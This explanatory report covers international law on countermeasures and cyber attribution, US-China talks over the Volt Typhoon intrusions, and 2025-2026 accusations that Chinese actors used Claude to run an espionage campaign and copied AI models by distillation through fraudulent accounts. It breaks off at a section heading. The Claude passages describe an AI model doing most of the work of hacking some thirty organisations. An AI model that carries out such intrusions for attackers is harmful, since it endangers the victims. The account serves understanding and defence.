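May did not need Russia's answer to expel the 23 diplomats. Under the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, a state can expel another's diplomats at any time without giving reasons. Lawyers call a hostile but lawful step like this retorsion. The rules are stricter for countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts that international law lets a wronged state take to make the responsible state stop.

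The usual starting point is the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a body of experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments treat much of them as binding custom. Under Article 43, a state that holds another responsible must notify it of the claim. The notifying state may say what the other should do to end the wrong and what form reparation should take, but it does not have to include any evidence.

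Article 52 also requires a victim state to take two steps before a countermeasure. It must call on the responsible state to meet its obligations, then notify that state of its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. Johnson's demand to the ambassador would have largely met the first requirement, since it described the wrong and what Russia had to do, but it did not include an offer to negotiate.

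The article also makes an exception for urgent countermeasures that a state needs to preserve its rights. The commission's commentary gives the example of a state withdrawing its money from the victim's banks before the victim can freeze it. The exception removes only the duty to notify the other state of the decision and offer talks, so as the article is worded, the victim must still call on that state to stop.

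Jeremy Wright, the British attorney general, objected to the notice requirement in a speech on 23 May 2018, ten weeks after May's statement (*Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, Wright 2018). He accepted the other limits on countermeasures. They must respond to an unlawful act and target only the state that committed it, so the victim has to be confident of its attribution. They cannot involve force, and they must be necessary and proportionate. But he said that Britain was not always obliged to give notice before responding to a covert cyber intrusion, and that international law could not require a countermeasure "to expose highly sensitive capabilities".

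Wright's exception for secrecy goes further than the urgency exception, because it would excuse silence even when there was plenty of time to send a notice. Just Security, a law and security website, found it unclear how far Wright meant it to reach. He said only that the secrecy must be necessary and proportionate to the original wrong.

Wright's worry may apply even to a notice that does not describe the planned response. Britain could announce that it would take countermeasures without saying that it had a way into a particular network. But access of this kind often depends on a flaw that the other side has not noticed, and a general warning could prompt technicians to check their systems and fix it.

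A stronger objection is that a countermeasure is supposed to make the other state stop, and a government that does not know why its servers are failing, or who is responsible, has no reason to change its behaviour. It may also mistake a secret countermeasure for an unprovoked attack. Wright's argument is most convincing when the countermeasure itself ends the harm, for instance by disabling the server an attack is coming from.

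Notice also protects the accuser from its own mistakes by giving a wrongly accused state a chance to object. According to the commission's commentary, a state taking countermeasures acts at its own risk. If it has blamed the wrong state, its response is unlawful.

### Where other governments stand

The American position is closer to the articles than Wright's is. Brian Egan, the State Department's legal adviser, said in November 2016 that before taking countermeasures, a victim state must generally call on the responsible state to stop, and that whether a demand was sufficient would depend on the circumstances. In 2020 Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, noted, without settling the question, that states disagreed about whether notice was necessary in every cyber case, given the need for secrecy or speed.

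In 2019, France and the Netherlands both cited urgency as a reason for acting without notice. The French armed forces ministry said that a victim could sometimes do so to protect its rights, particularly in cyberspace, where attackers hide their tracks. The Dutch government accepted that notice was generally required, except when a state had to act immediately to enforce its rights and prevent further damage. Neither government claimed, as Wright had, that protecting a capability was enough to justify acting without notice.

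In a 2019 submission to UN talks, China argued that states had not agreed on the law of state responsibility and so had no legal basis for discussing how it applied to cyberspace. Other governments also distrust countermeasures. *Opportunities for Public and Private Attribution of Cyber Operations* (Derian-Toth, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) recounts how UN talks broke down in 2017, when Cuba's representative argued that the proposed text would legitimize "unilateral punitive force actions" by states claiming to be victims. China might therefore read a formal US notice under Article 52 as a threat with no legal standing.

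It is also unclear whether stealing data gives the victim any right to take countermeasures. Wright said that international law had no specific rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, beyond the ban on coercive intervention in another state's affairs. On that view, a state that secretly copied a file from a British company might have done nothing that allowed Britain to respond with an otherwise unlawful act. France, by contrast, says that breaking into French systems may violate its sovereignty. The theft of an AI model could therefore justify countermeasures by France but not by Britain.

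### Whether an accuser must show its evidence

No general rule of international law requires a state to publish its evidence when it accuses another. Wright said so in his speech, and added that Britain sometimes made its accusations publicly and sometimes "only to the country concerned". Egan had taken the same position on evidence in 2016, and France did so in 2019.

The nearest thing to a rule requiring accusers to share evidence is in a 2015 UN report by government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, which says that accusations against states "should be substantiated". The report is not binding and does not specify how much evidence the accuser should show, or to whom. China regularly cites the principle and asks for sufficient evidence. Since the United States also supported the report, Beijing can present an American refusal to share evidence as a broken promise, even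 if it breaks no law.

A state may need to share evidence for political reasons even when the law does not require it, as the FBI found after the Sony attack. After the Salisbury poisoning in 2018, Britain gave different evidence to the OPCW, its allies and the public at different times.

If a dispute reaches an international court, however, the accuser has to prove its claims. In 2003 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had not proved that Iran fired the missile that hit an American-flagged tanker in 1987. But judges can accept indirect evidence when the other state holds the direct evidence.

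Britain brought the International Court of Justice's first case, against Albania, after two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel in October 1946 and dozens of sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines. It also refused to hand over some of its naval orders, citing secrecy, but the judges did not hold this against it. They reasoned that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge, because Albania watched the channel so closely. In 1949 they held Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships, without deciding who had laid the mines.

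## American talks with China about the Volt Typhoon intrusions

Russia and North Korea denied every accusation, but Chinese officials came closer to an admission at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024. American officials complained about Chinese intrusions into computer networks at ports, water utilities and airports in the United States, and most of them left believing that China had confirmed its part in the campaign. China still publicly denies involvement.

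Security researchers call the campaign Volt Typhoon. American officials concluded that the hackers wanted a foothold in the networks so that the Chinese army could cause damage quickly in a future war. The hackers do not seem to have been after emails or trade secrets.

### Public warnings to the companies at risk

Cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand published the first joint advisory on 24 May 2023, according to Security Magazine. The advisory explained how hackers working for the Chinese state got into infrastructure networks and stayed there, so that companies could look for them.

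Early in 2024 the FBI's director, Christopher Wray, warned a House committee about Chinese attacks on infrastructure. News then broke that the American government had dismantled the group's botnet, a network of hijacked devices, as Digital Watch's *Intelligence advisory* recounts. A second joint advisory appeared on 7 February. TSA (2024), the American agency for transport security, announced that officials had confirmed break-ins in the communications, energy, transport and water sectors. There were signs that the hackers had kept their access to some victims for at least five years.

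In March 2024, CISA, the agency that helps American companies defend themselves against hackers, published a fact sheet for the heads of infrastructure companies. The agency assessed that Volt Typhoon was preparing for "disruptive or destructive cyber activity" in a major crisis or conflict with the United States (CISA 2024).

These warnings showed the hackers which of their methods the Americans recognized. Officials presumably accepted this because companies and local authorities run most of the networks and had to know what to look for. If officials had told only Beijing, they would have been relying on the hackers' own government to remove them. Officials could also explain what the hackers wanted without a secret source. A water utility holds few secrets worth stealing, so the choice of victims was some evidence that the purpose was not ordinary espionage.

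### What Wang Lei said in Geneva

Biden also complained privately to Xi about Chinese cyberattacks on civilian infrastructure when they met in Lima in November 2024. The Wall Street Journal revealed the Geneva meeting the following April, in an article preserved in Conservatively Speakin's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (2025). Before that meeting, American officials were used to their Chinese counterparts blaming Volt Typhoon on a criminal group or accusing Washington of an overactive imagination.

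The meeting lasted half a day. Nate Fick, the State Department's ambassador for cyberspace, led the talks, and officials from the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies took part. The Americans said that China did not seem to understand how dangerous it was to establish access to civilian infrastructure, or to what extent the United States would consider it an act of war. They also wanted to convey that they doubted Xi and other leaders fully knew what the hackers were doing.

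Putting the complaint this way gave Xi a chance to stop the hacking without admitting that he had ordered it, much as Theresa May's second explanation would have let Russia say it had lost control of its poison. It also put few sources at risk, since the Americans had already published their main findings.

According to current and former American officials, Wang Lei, a senior cyber official at China's foreign ministry, indicated that the break-ins resulted from American military support for Taiwan, which China claims. Neither he nor his colleagues said directly that China was responsible. A former official told the Journal that the remarks were indirect and somewhat ambiguous, but that most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning about Taiwan.

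The evidence for this is thin. Nobody has published a transcript, and every account of what Wang said comes from unnamed Americans. The word "most" also suggests that some people in the room were unconvinced. Wang may have meant only that American policy on Taiwan was making relations worse in general. The evidence supports little more than the claim in the title of Bruce Schneier's blog post about the Journal's article, *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025).

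Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security firm SentinelOne, told the Journal that a Chinese official would probably acknowledge the break-ins only on instructions from the top of Xi's government. He thought Beijing wanted the incoming Trump administration to know that China had this capability and would use it. American officials briefed Trump's transition team on the meeting. But Cary assumes that Wang's remarks were an acknowledgement, so his argument is not evidence that they were.

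If Cary is right, China had a reason to want the Americans to know. Secret access to a power grid cannot deter anyone, just as Obama's secret plan to plant cyber weapons in Russian infrastructure could not deter Putin. Once the Americans had found some of the access, China could at least use it to frighten them, and their complaint gave Wang a chance to do so. A private notice is unlikely to persuade a state to stop if that state benefits from being suspected.

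The delegation also raised Salt Typhoon but largely set that complaint aside. In this separate campaign, hackers working for China's Ministry of State Security had broken into American telephone companies and spied on senior officials' calls and texts. American officials regarded it as closer to traditional espionage, like the theft of personnel records in 2015.

### After the Geneva meeting

China rejected the Journal's story. Its embassy in Washington did not answer specific questions about the meeting but accused the United States of "using cybersecurity to smear and slander China". Wang's ambiguity made this easier because he had said nothing the embassy would have to contradict.

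Days later China made its own accusation. Chen, Master and Lee reported in *China accuses US of launching 'advanced' cyberattacks, names alleged NSA agents* on 15 April 2025 that police in Harbin had put three alleged NSA agents on a wanted list over attacks during the Asian Winter Games in February. China said it had also raised its concerns with the United States. In October 2025 the Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center, which keeps China's standard time.

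The Journal reported that Trump officials wanted more offensive cyber operations against China, while the administration planned to dismiss hundreds of cybersecurity workers and had just fired the NSA's director.

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department and the FBI said they had seized internet domains used by two hacking platforms. They said a group called QTFY ran the platforms and sold hacking services to customers including the Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group's victims included NASA, the Federal Reserve and the US Senate, according to Outlook India's *China Rejects US ‘State-Sponsored Hacking’ Charge, Accuses Washington Of Double Standards*. The next day Lin Jian, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, replied that the accusation "lacks evidence". He also complained that Washington had never responded about the time centre, according to *China rejects US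 cyber smear* (Feng, 2026). Each government was now accusing the other of preparing to sabotage its infrastructure.

Public exposure and the loss of its old botnet evidently did not stop Volt Typhoon, which built a new hacking network after the American crackdown. In October 2026, *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described new research into a three-year operation against government, defence and infrastructure networks. Sources said the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities and utilities.

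### The Incidents at Sea Agreement as a model

Almost three years before the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese researchers had tried to work out how their governments should handle such complaints. *Managing U.S.-China Tensions Over Public Cyber Attribution* (Levite, Lu and colleagues, 2022) collects papers from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in Washington and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. Each paper gives its authors' own views. The participants found the joint recommendations broadly acceptable but did not negotiate every word, and the recommendations did not bind either government.

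Scott Collard, then a scholar at Carnegie, found a model in the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972. In the 1960s their ships and aircraft had harassed each other with dangerous manoeuvres, known as "bumping", that caused collisions and deaths. The agreement prohibited such behaviour. Each side also promised to give notice of potentially dangerous activities, to pass complaints through the military attachés at its embassies, and to meet the other every year to review the agreement. Collard credits the private channel with reducing the pressure on governments to respond to incidents in public.

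He also describes how a captain responds when another vessel behaves dangerously. The captain first broadcasts that vessel's identity and position, so that nearby ships can protect themselves and the other crew can correct a mistake. The captain then reports to a higher authority, which sends the technical details privately to its foreign counterpart. Officials there can find out whether a fault, an error or an order caused the incident, and can reprimand a reckless pilot or captain without involving their leaders.

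The Americans handled Volt Typhoon in a similar order, warning the companies at risk before taking the complaint to Beijing. But the case differed from encounters at sea, where a captain can usually see whose ship is coming too close and both navies wanted to avoid collisions. The hackers were hiding, and the access Washington wanted them to give up was the whole purpose of the operation. Collard concedes that cyberspace involves more kinds of actors, weaker law and perhaps zero-sum competition.

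His comparison with submarines fits Volt Typhoon better. A navy that detects a foreign submarine has to identify it from technical clues, with varying confidence, and rarely shows its evidence because that would reveal how well it can listen.

### Why Chinese researchers object to public accusations

Fan Yang, a legal scholar at Xiamen University, objects to "ill-substantiated" public accusations. Fan argues that they do little to deter the accused state and lead it to treat every accusation as slander. In Fan's view, the standard of evidence should depend on what the accuser plans to do with it. A state that claims the right to self-defence would need the strongest case. The usual standard would be "clear and convincing" evidence, meaning that the claim is substantially more likely to be true than false. The evidence would also need enough detail for others to check the claim.

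Fan also proposes requiring a state to request a confidential consultation, with a time limit, before it publicly accuses another. The model is the World Trade Organization, where governments must consult each other before a panel hears their dispute. A private consultation would not force the accused government into an awkward public position, and Fan expects less argument over evidence at that stage because there would be no audience to convince.

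Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai institutes explains why Chinese officials can find an accusation weak even when Washington considers it solid. American investigators can get information from internet and financial companies in their own country that Chinese officials cannot readily access. Chinese officials also wonder why Washington goes public when it could use existing channels, and suspect it of trying to shame China. Lu sees a double standard, since the United States conducts similar operations and has not accepted China's proposal that both countries refrain from cyber operations against each other.

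Lu wants a "buffer period" for private talks before any accusation becomes public. He observes that no country had ever admitted its intelligence services' part in a cyberattack, but that an accused state may deny an operation and quietly end it. Wang's remarks in Geneva were unusual given that history, though the Volt Typhoon intrusions continued.

Xu Manshu, also of the Shanghai institutes, thinks that leaders must reach an understanding before their officials can settle particular cases. Xu cites the 2015 agreement between Obama and Xi and the June 2021 summit, at which Biden gave Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that hackers should leave alone. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, citing Russian sources, reported that the American and Russian governments then resumed cooperation and acted against several criminal hacking groups. Criminals are an easier subject for such talks because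 a government can act against them without giving up an operation of its own.

The Americans answered the demand for evidence by arguing that the Chinese government controls its networks well enough to know whether an accusation is true, and that no country gives up its best intelligence sources to prove a point. Ariel Levite and June Lee of Carnegie add that the government of a tightly monitored country probably at least tolerates the hackers who work from there, especially if it ignores repeated warnings.

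That answer is weaker if the accuser doubts that the other side's leaders know what their own hackers are doing, and the Americans said in Geneva that they had this doubt. If Xi did not know, he would need evidence to find out whether his officials were lying to him. If he already knew, the evidence would mainly help his security services trace American sources.

### Why American officials go public

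Jon Bateman of Carnegie writes that American officials hope exposure will embarrass the accused government into changing its behaviour, though most American experts think exposure alone is too weak for that. The United States therefore often adds sanctions or criminal charges, which under American law must name their targets. Exposure may also discourage individual hackers, he writes, because they lose the chance to travel or to work for legitimate companies, and their units may have to stop work to investigate how they were caught.

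Some of the aims require a public accusation. Companies defend themselves better if they know which state is targeting them. If Washington sends a message only to Beijing, Russia does not learn what the United States will not tolerate. Allies can join a public accusation, as the European Union, NATO, Britain and others did in 2021 when the United States blamed China's Ministry of State Security for malicious hacking. Bateman adds that a state may take a public accusation more seriously because the accuser has risked its sources to make it.

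American officials also cannot always keep these matters quiet. A senator, not the administration, was the first to openly blame Iran for attacks on American banks. Security companies publish their own findings, and officials leak. If Washington offers Beijing a confidential notice, it cannot guarantee that the notice will stay confidential, as the Journal's article about Geneva later confirmed.

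Bateman also lists the reasons for staying silent, roughly in order of importance, starting with doubtful attribution and the loss of intelligence sources. He also mentions that public accusations can create pressure at home for stronger retaliation than the government wants, and that quiet diplomacy may work better. But he found little American support for giving up public accusations, and most critics wanted harsher punishment to go with them.

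He found no case in which the US government publicly blamed a state for a cyber operation and turned out to be wrong. This partly answers Fan's complaint about reckless accusations, but outsiders cannot easily disprove an accusation when most of the evidence is secret.

### What the two sides recommended

Lu and George Perkovich of Carnegie wrote the conclusion, which makes seven recommendations. They called these modest because neither government would have to redefine its core interests. The main one would make private notice the usual first step in a complaint, and the other six were meant to make complaints easier to handle.

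They wanted an accuser to say whether the other state had broken a law, a norm or a bilateral promise, or had only harmed the accuser's own interests. They wanted both governments and their companies to get better at attribution, so that officials could discuss specific cases on more equal terms. They also called for regular dialogue and suggested that American officials stop harshly condemning kinds of spying that the United States also does. Washington could announce, without naming the state, that it was confident which state was behind an intrusion and that it would respond.

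The two governments would also agree on how to hack responsibly, for instance by using tools that do not spread out of control or leave openings for criminals. They would discuss what consequences a state should face for taking countermeasures based on unsubstantiated allegations or for ignoring well-founded ones. They would begin by cooperating against ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, because it threatened both countries and caused little friction between them.

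Under the proposal for private notice, the victim state would take its complaint to the suspect through an official channel or an unofficial one that both leaderships recognized. In return, the suspect would have to agree to investigate, report the results and explain what it had done to prevent a repeat. The victim would check the outcome with its own intelligence. If the suspect showed no good will within a set time, the victim could go public with evidence in proportion to any retaliation it planned. Perkovich and Lu accepted that it would be unrealistic for Washington to rely on this without credible assurances that China would act on its complaints.

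Volt Typhoon shows how hard those conditions are to meet. Chinese officials first blamed criminals. Later, if the Americans understood Wang correctly, he gave a reason for the hacking but did not promise to stop it. Even if he had promised that the hackers would leave, the Americans could not have searched every utility and port to check.

The victim also has to keep its notice from exposing the source it would need to check the suspect's answer and whether the suspect kept its word.

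## American accusations of AI-run espionage and model copying, 2025–2026

The developer of a commercial AI model often has evidence of misuse before any government does, because it keeps records of how customers use the model. It can then accuse a foreign state without waiting for its own government, as the security company Mandiant did in 2013. Between November 2025 and June 2026, Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, accused a Chinese state-sponsored group of spying with Claude and four Chinese companies of copying it. The US government made its own accusations about the copying in April and September 2026.

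### Whom Anthropic told about the espionage

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the company noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and coordinated with the authorities. It also informed industry partners. It told the public on 13 November, about two months after noticing the activity.

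Anthropic had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers tried to break into about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

The hackers were probably among the first to learn that Anthropic had caught them, since they would have noticed their accounts closing. An intelligence service might have left some accounts open to see what the group did next, but the hackers were using Anthropic's product to attack other people, and each day of watching would have put those people at greater risk.

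Anthropic did not mention sending any message to Beijing. The authorities it informed had two months to notify Beijing privately before the story came out, but if any did, they did not disclose it.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic also published a 13-page report on the campaign. It describes the stages of the attack but does not identify the victims, list any internet addresses that other companies could check for, or explain why Anthropic blamed China. The hackers mostly used freely available software, so their tools were a weaker clue than the custom malware in the Sony case. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only how people used Claude. Such records seldom show who employs the users. Readers cannot tell whether Anthropic had help from the authorities or other companies.

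Outside experts criticised Anthropic for publishing much less evidence than Mandiant had in 2013. Martin Zugec of the security firm Bitdefender told BBC News that Anthropic had made bold claims without verifiable evidence. Much of the criticism concerned how much the model had done by itself. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that the hackers could have got so much more out of the model than everyone else did.

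A day after publishing, Anthropic corrected its description of the attack's speed. It had written that Claude made thousands of requests per second, but the correct figure was thousands in total, often several per second. The mistake had no bearing on who was responsible, but it gave sceptics another reason to doubt Anthropic when it was asking for their trust.

Chinese officials replied that China opposes all forms of hacking. Anthropic had published no evidence of China's involvement, so the officials did not have to address any.

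Because Anthropic withheld the evidence, its report gave the hackers little help. They learned that the sustained nature of their activity had eventually exposed them, but not which accounts or mistakes had led Anthropic to China. But other possible victims could not use the report to search their own networks. Anthropic had shared information privately with the organisations it knew the hackers had affected, so much of the protective benefit came from those messages.

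### The copying accusations of February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude by distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained about DeepSeek the same month in a letter to the House committee on China, according to Defense One (2026).

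This time Anthropic explained how it had identified the culprits. It traced the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, matched data attached to other requests with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and compared the timing of MiniMax's activity with the company's published product plans. Other American companies had seen some of the same actors on their platforms. Attribution was easier than in the espionage case because Anthropic was accusing companies and did not claim that the Chinese government had ordered the copying.

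The number of exchanges is less certain than the identity of the developers. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers used services that resell access to it. Anthropic wrote that one such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Counting the exchanges means separating the two, and Anthropic did not publish the data others would need to repeat the count.

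It was also unclear how much of this was wrongful. Anthropic acknowledged that distillation is a legitimate method that developers routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models. It objected that the three companies had used false accounts and broken its terms of service. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins.

Anthropic also had its own interests in the matter. It competes with the companies it accused, and it had long supported American limits on chip exports to China. It argued that the copying showed why the limits were needed, since the Chinese companies' rapid progress would look like proof that the limits had failed if the companies had not used stolen answers. That argument may be right, but a government weighing whether to repeat the accusation would have to check the evidence for itself.

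### What the accused companies could learn

By explaining its attributions, Anthropic showed the three companies which mistakes had exposed them. DeepSeek learned that shared payment methods and coordinated timing had linked its accounts, and Moonshot learned that data attached to its requests had pointed to its staff. In September, American agencies said Chinese developers were automatically removing identifying data from their requests. The developers may have started doing this because of what Anthropic published, but the campaigns the agencies described went back to 2024, so the practice may be older.

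Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still going on. It saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic did not disclose when it cut MiniMax off, whereas it had closed the spies' accounts as soon as it identified them. The difference makes sense, because the copying mainly harmed Anthropic itself, which could decide how much more of it to accept in return for learning how its rival worked.

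### The White House memo and the letter about Alibaba

On 23 April Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, made the accusation official in a memo quoted by PBS (2026). He blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" for deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns and promised to work with American AI companies to identify them. A day earlier a House committee had advanced a bill that would publicly list the companies responsible and authorize sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

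Kratsios did not name any companies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that Trump was preparing to visit Beijing the next month, where he was expected to seek economic concessions. Leaving out the names may have been a courtesy before the visit, but Anthropic had already published three of them in February, so the government could no longer keep the accusations against those companies private. TechRadar reported that the State Department also named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in a cable asking American diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments.

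The Chinese embassy called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*. An article published by Fudan University in Shanghai treated the memo as evidence of American unease about China's progress, especially in open-source models.

Anthropic made its next accusation of copying in a letter dated 10 June. The company told Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had held 28.8 million exchanges with Claude through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Euronext, the campaign lasted from 22 April, the day before the memo, to 5 June. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, and nearly all of it took place after the White House had publicly condemned the practice. Alibaba may have thought it was not being monitored, because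 Anthropic had not named it in February.

The letter also went to White House officials, and Bloomberg obtained a copy, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic was asking its own government for help, but the letter had the effect of a public accusation once Bloomberg reported it. Fortune's *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* (2026) connected the dispute to Anthropic's planned share sale, since investors wanted to know how well the company could protect its technology from Chinese competitors.

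A panel of officials from several agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had not listed them because it wanted to avoid friction with Beijing.

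### The private complaint in Chengdu

In July officials from the US Commerce Department raised the copying with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu and warned that some of it could amount to theft of intellectual property. Reuters revealed the exchange in November, in an article that Khaleej Times published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). An American official told Reuters that the regulators had defended distillation as a standard technique, and that they had said they were open to acting where it constituted theft but had made no concrete commitments.

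This was a better answer than Russia gave Obama or Britain, because it accepted that some copying could be wrong. The Americans could then have shown China which cases were wrong and asked it to act on them. It is not publicly known whether they gave the Chinese any evidence about particular companies. In 2015 a list of names had led China to arrest several hackers, but hacking was already a crime there. Reuters described distillation as legal, so Chinese regulators would first have had to agree on what made these cases theft.

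On 23 July the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also made a public threat, writing on X that sanctions and Entity List designations "will be on the table" when distillation became theft. Four days later China's Commerce Ministry told Washington to stop "smearing and sanction threats" and claimed that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *China Criticizes US 'Smearing, Sanction Threats' Against Chinese AI Firms* (2026). Any regulator willing to act after Chengdu would now have appeared to be giving in to a threat.

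### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA published a joint advisory accusing the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of copying American models. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies also listed which models each company had targeted and what it had wanted from them.

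The advisory came a little over two weeks before Xi visited Washington, where the two governments agreed to set up the AI incident channel. Obama had publicly threatened Xi at about the same stage in 2015. The Trump administration may have wanted similar pressure, or the agencies may simply have finished their work then. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* observed that accusations often take this form shortly before officials discuss sanctions. Whatever the reason for its timing, the advisory was useful to AI companies because it told them what to look for.

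China's Commerce Ministry responded the next day. It called the claims groundless, accused the United States of seeking a monopoly and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by Broadband Breakfast. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning credited China's progress to its own strength in technology. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

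The Commerce Ministry also pointed out that distillation was common practice among AI companies, including American ones, as Anthropic had acknowledged in February. But the Americans were complaining about false accounts and the evasion of limits on who could use the models. By arguing about the technique, Beijing avoided saying whether the six companies had used false accounts.

### What the advisory gave away

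Much of the advisory used public information and did not risk exposing secret sources. SecureWorld notes that the agencies used DeepSeek's own technical report to dispute the low training cost that had made the company famous. They also described MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours, a detail Anthropic had made public in February. But the six companies could still compare the list of models with their own records to see which of their activities the Americans had missed.

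Some claims are harder to explain from American records alone. The agencies wrote that Moonshot had used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic's logs could show that Moonshot's people had asked Fable 5 many questions, but not what Moonshot did with the answers. Investigators could have inferred the training from the timing and subjects of the questions, as Anthropic did with MiniMax. They could also have had a source inside Moonshot, and the accusation gave the company's security staff a reason to look for one.

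The agencies also advised AI companies to give suspected copiers worse answers without telling them, because a copier that knew would look for a way around the change. They said companies should tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about it. Customers whom a company wrongly suspects have no chance to object, since they aren't told either. The agencies weakened the tactic by recommending it in public, because the six companies now knew to test the answers they received, though they may still find it hard to be sure that the answers are good.

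### Awareness and direction

SecureWorld found that the agencies offered the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness" as an inference and gave no direct evidence that the state had directed or coordinated the copying. The agencies may have had no such evidence, or they may have been protecting it. Chinese officials could not tell which, so they learned little from the phrase about American intelligence on their government.

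An accusation that a government knew about a company's conduct supports a weaker legal claim than an accusation that it directed that conduct. Under the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for a private company's conduct if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Knowledge alone is not enough. In the Corfu Channel case, knowledge did make Albania responsible, but only for its own failure to warn ships of a danger to life. A breach of a company's terms of service is a much weaker basis for a claim against a government. The 2015 agreement does not settle the matter either, since a government can know of a theft without supporting it.

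Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers. That finding makes it more likely that officials knew companies were learning from American models, but it does not show that they knew about the false accounts.

After the Chengdu meetings and the advisory, which listed six names, Beijing could no longer say it was unaware of the accusation. Like the American complaint in Geneva, the weaker claim let China act without admitting that it had ordered anything. But because the claim was public, even acting on it looked like a concession.

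### Whether the copying stopped

The accusers say that copying continued after they made their accusations public. Anthropic publicly accused Moonshot in February, but according to the September advisory, Moonshot also copied Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June. In September, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), Anthropic reported that it had disrupted further copying by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. OpenAI said it had stopped an attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning and linked part of that attempt to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the improvements in Kimi K3 and credits them to changes in the model's design.

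These reports come from companies that have become better at finding copying and have reasons to publicize it, so they cannot show whether the total amount of copying has risen or fallen. Reuters' documents provide some independent evidence that distillation has become mainstream in Chinese industry, but the documents cover every kind of distillation, and some date from before the accusations.

Washington has been slow to carry out its threats. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that by mid-October the US government had not put any company on the Entity List for distillation. In November the Commerce Department added a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, but it cited the risk that advanced chips would reach unauthorized users, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. Alibaba denied the subsidiary had ever diverted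 chips. Writers for Just Security argued that companies' technical defences had proved insufficient and proposed penalties that increase in stages.

The defences may still be having some effect. Anthropic added more in October, including limits on how users can edit earlier parts of a conversation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that measures against distillation would probably slow some Chinese companies' smaller updates first, because those rely more on other models' answers. He expected American limits on overseas computing to matter more for their largest new models. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing.

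## The AI incident channel agreed by the United States and China in 2026

Twelve days after American agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying AI models, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed that the two governments warn each other about serious AI incidents. Within a week, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to set up a channel for these warnings. Their published agreement leaves open whether either government could use the channel to report an attack it suspects the other of carrying out.

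### From the Manhattan talks to the Shenzhen summit

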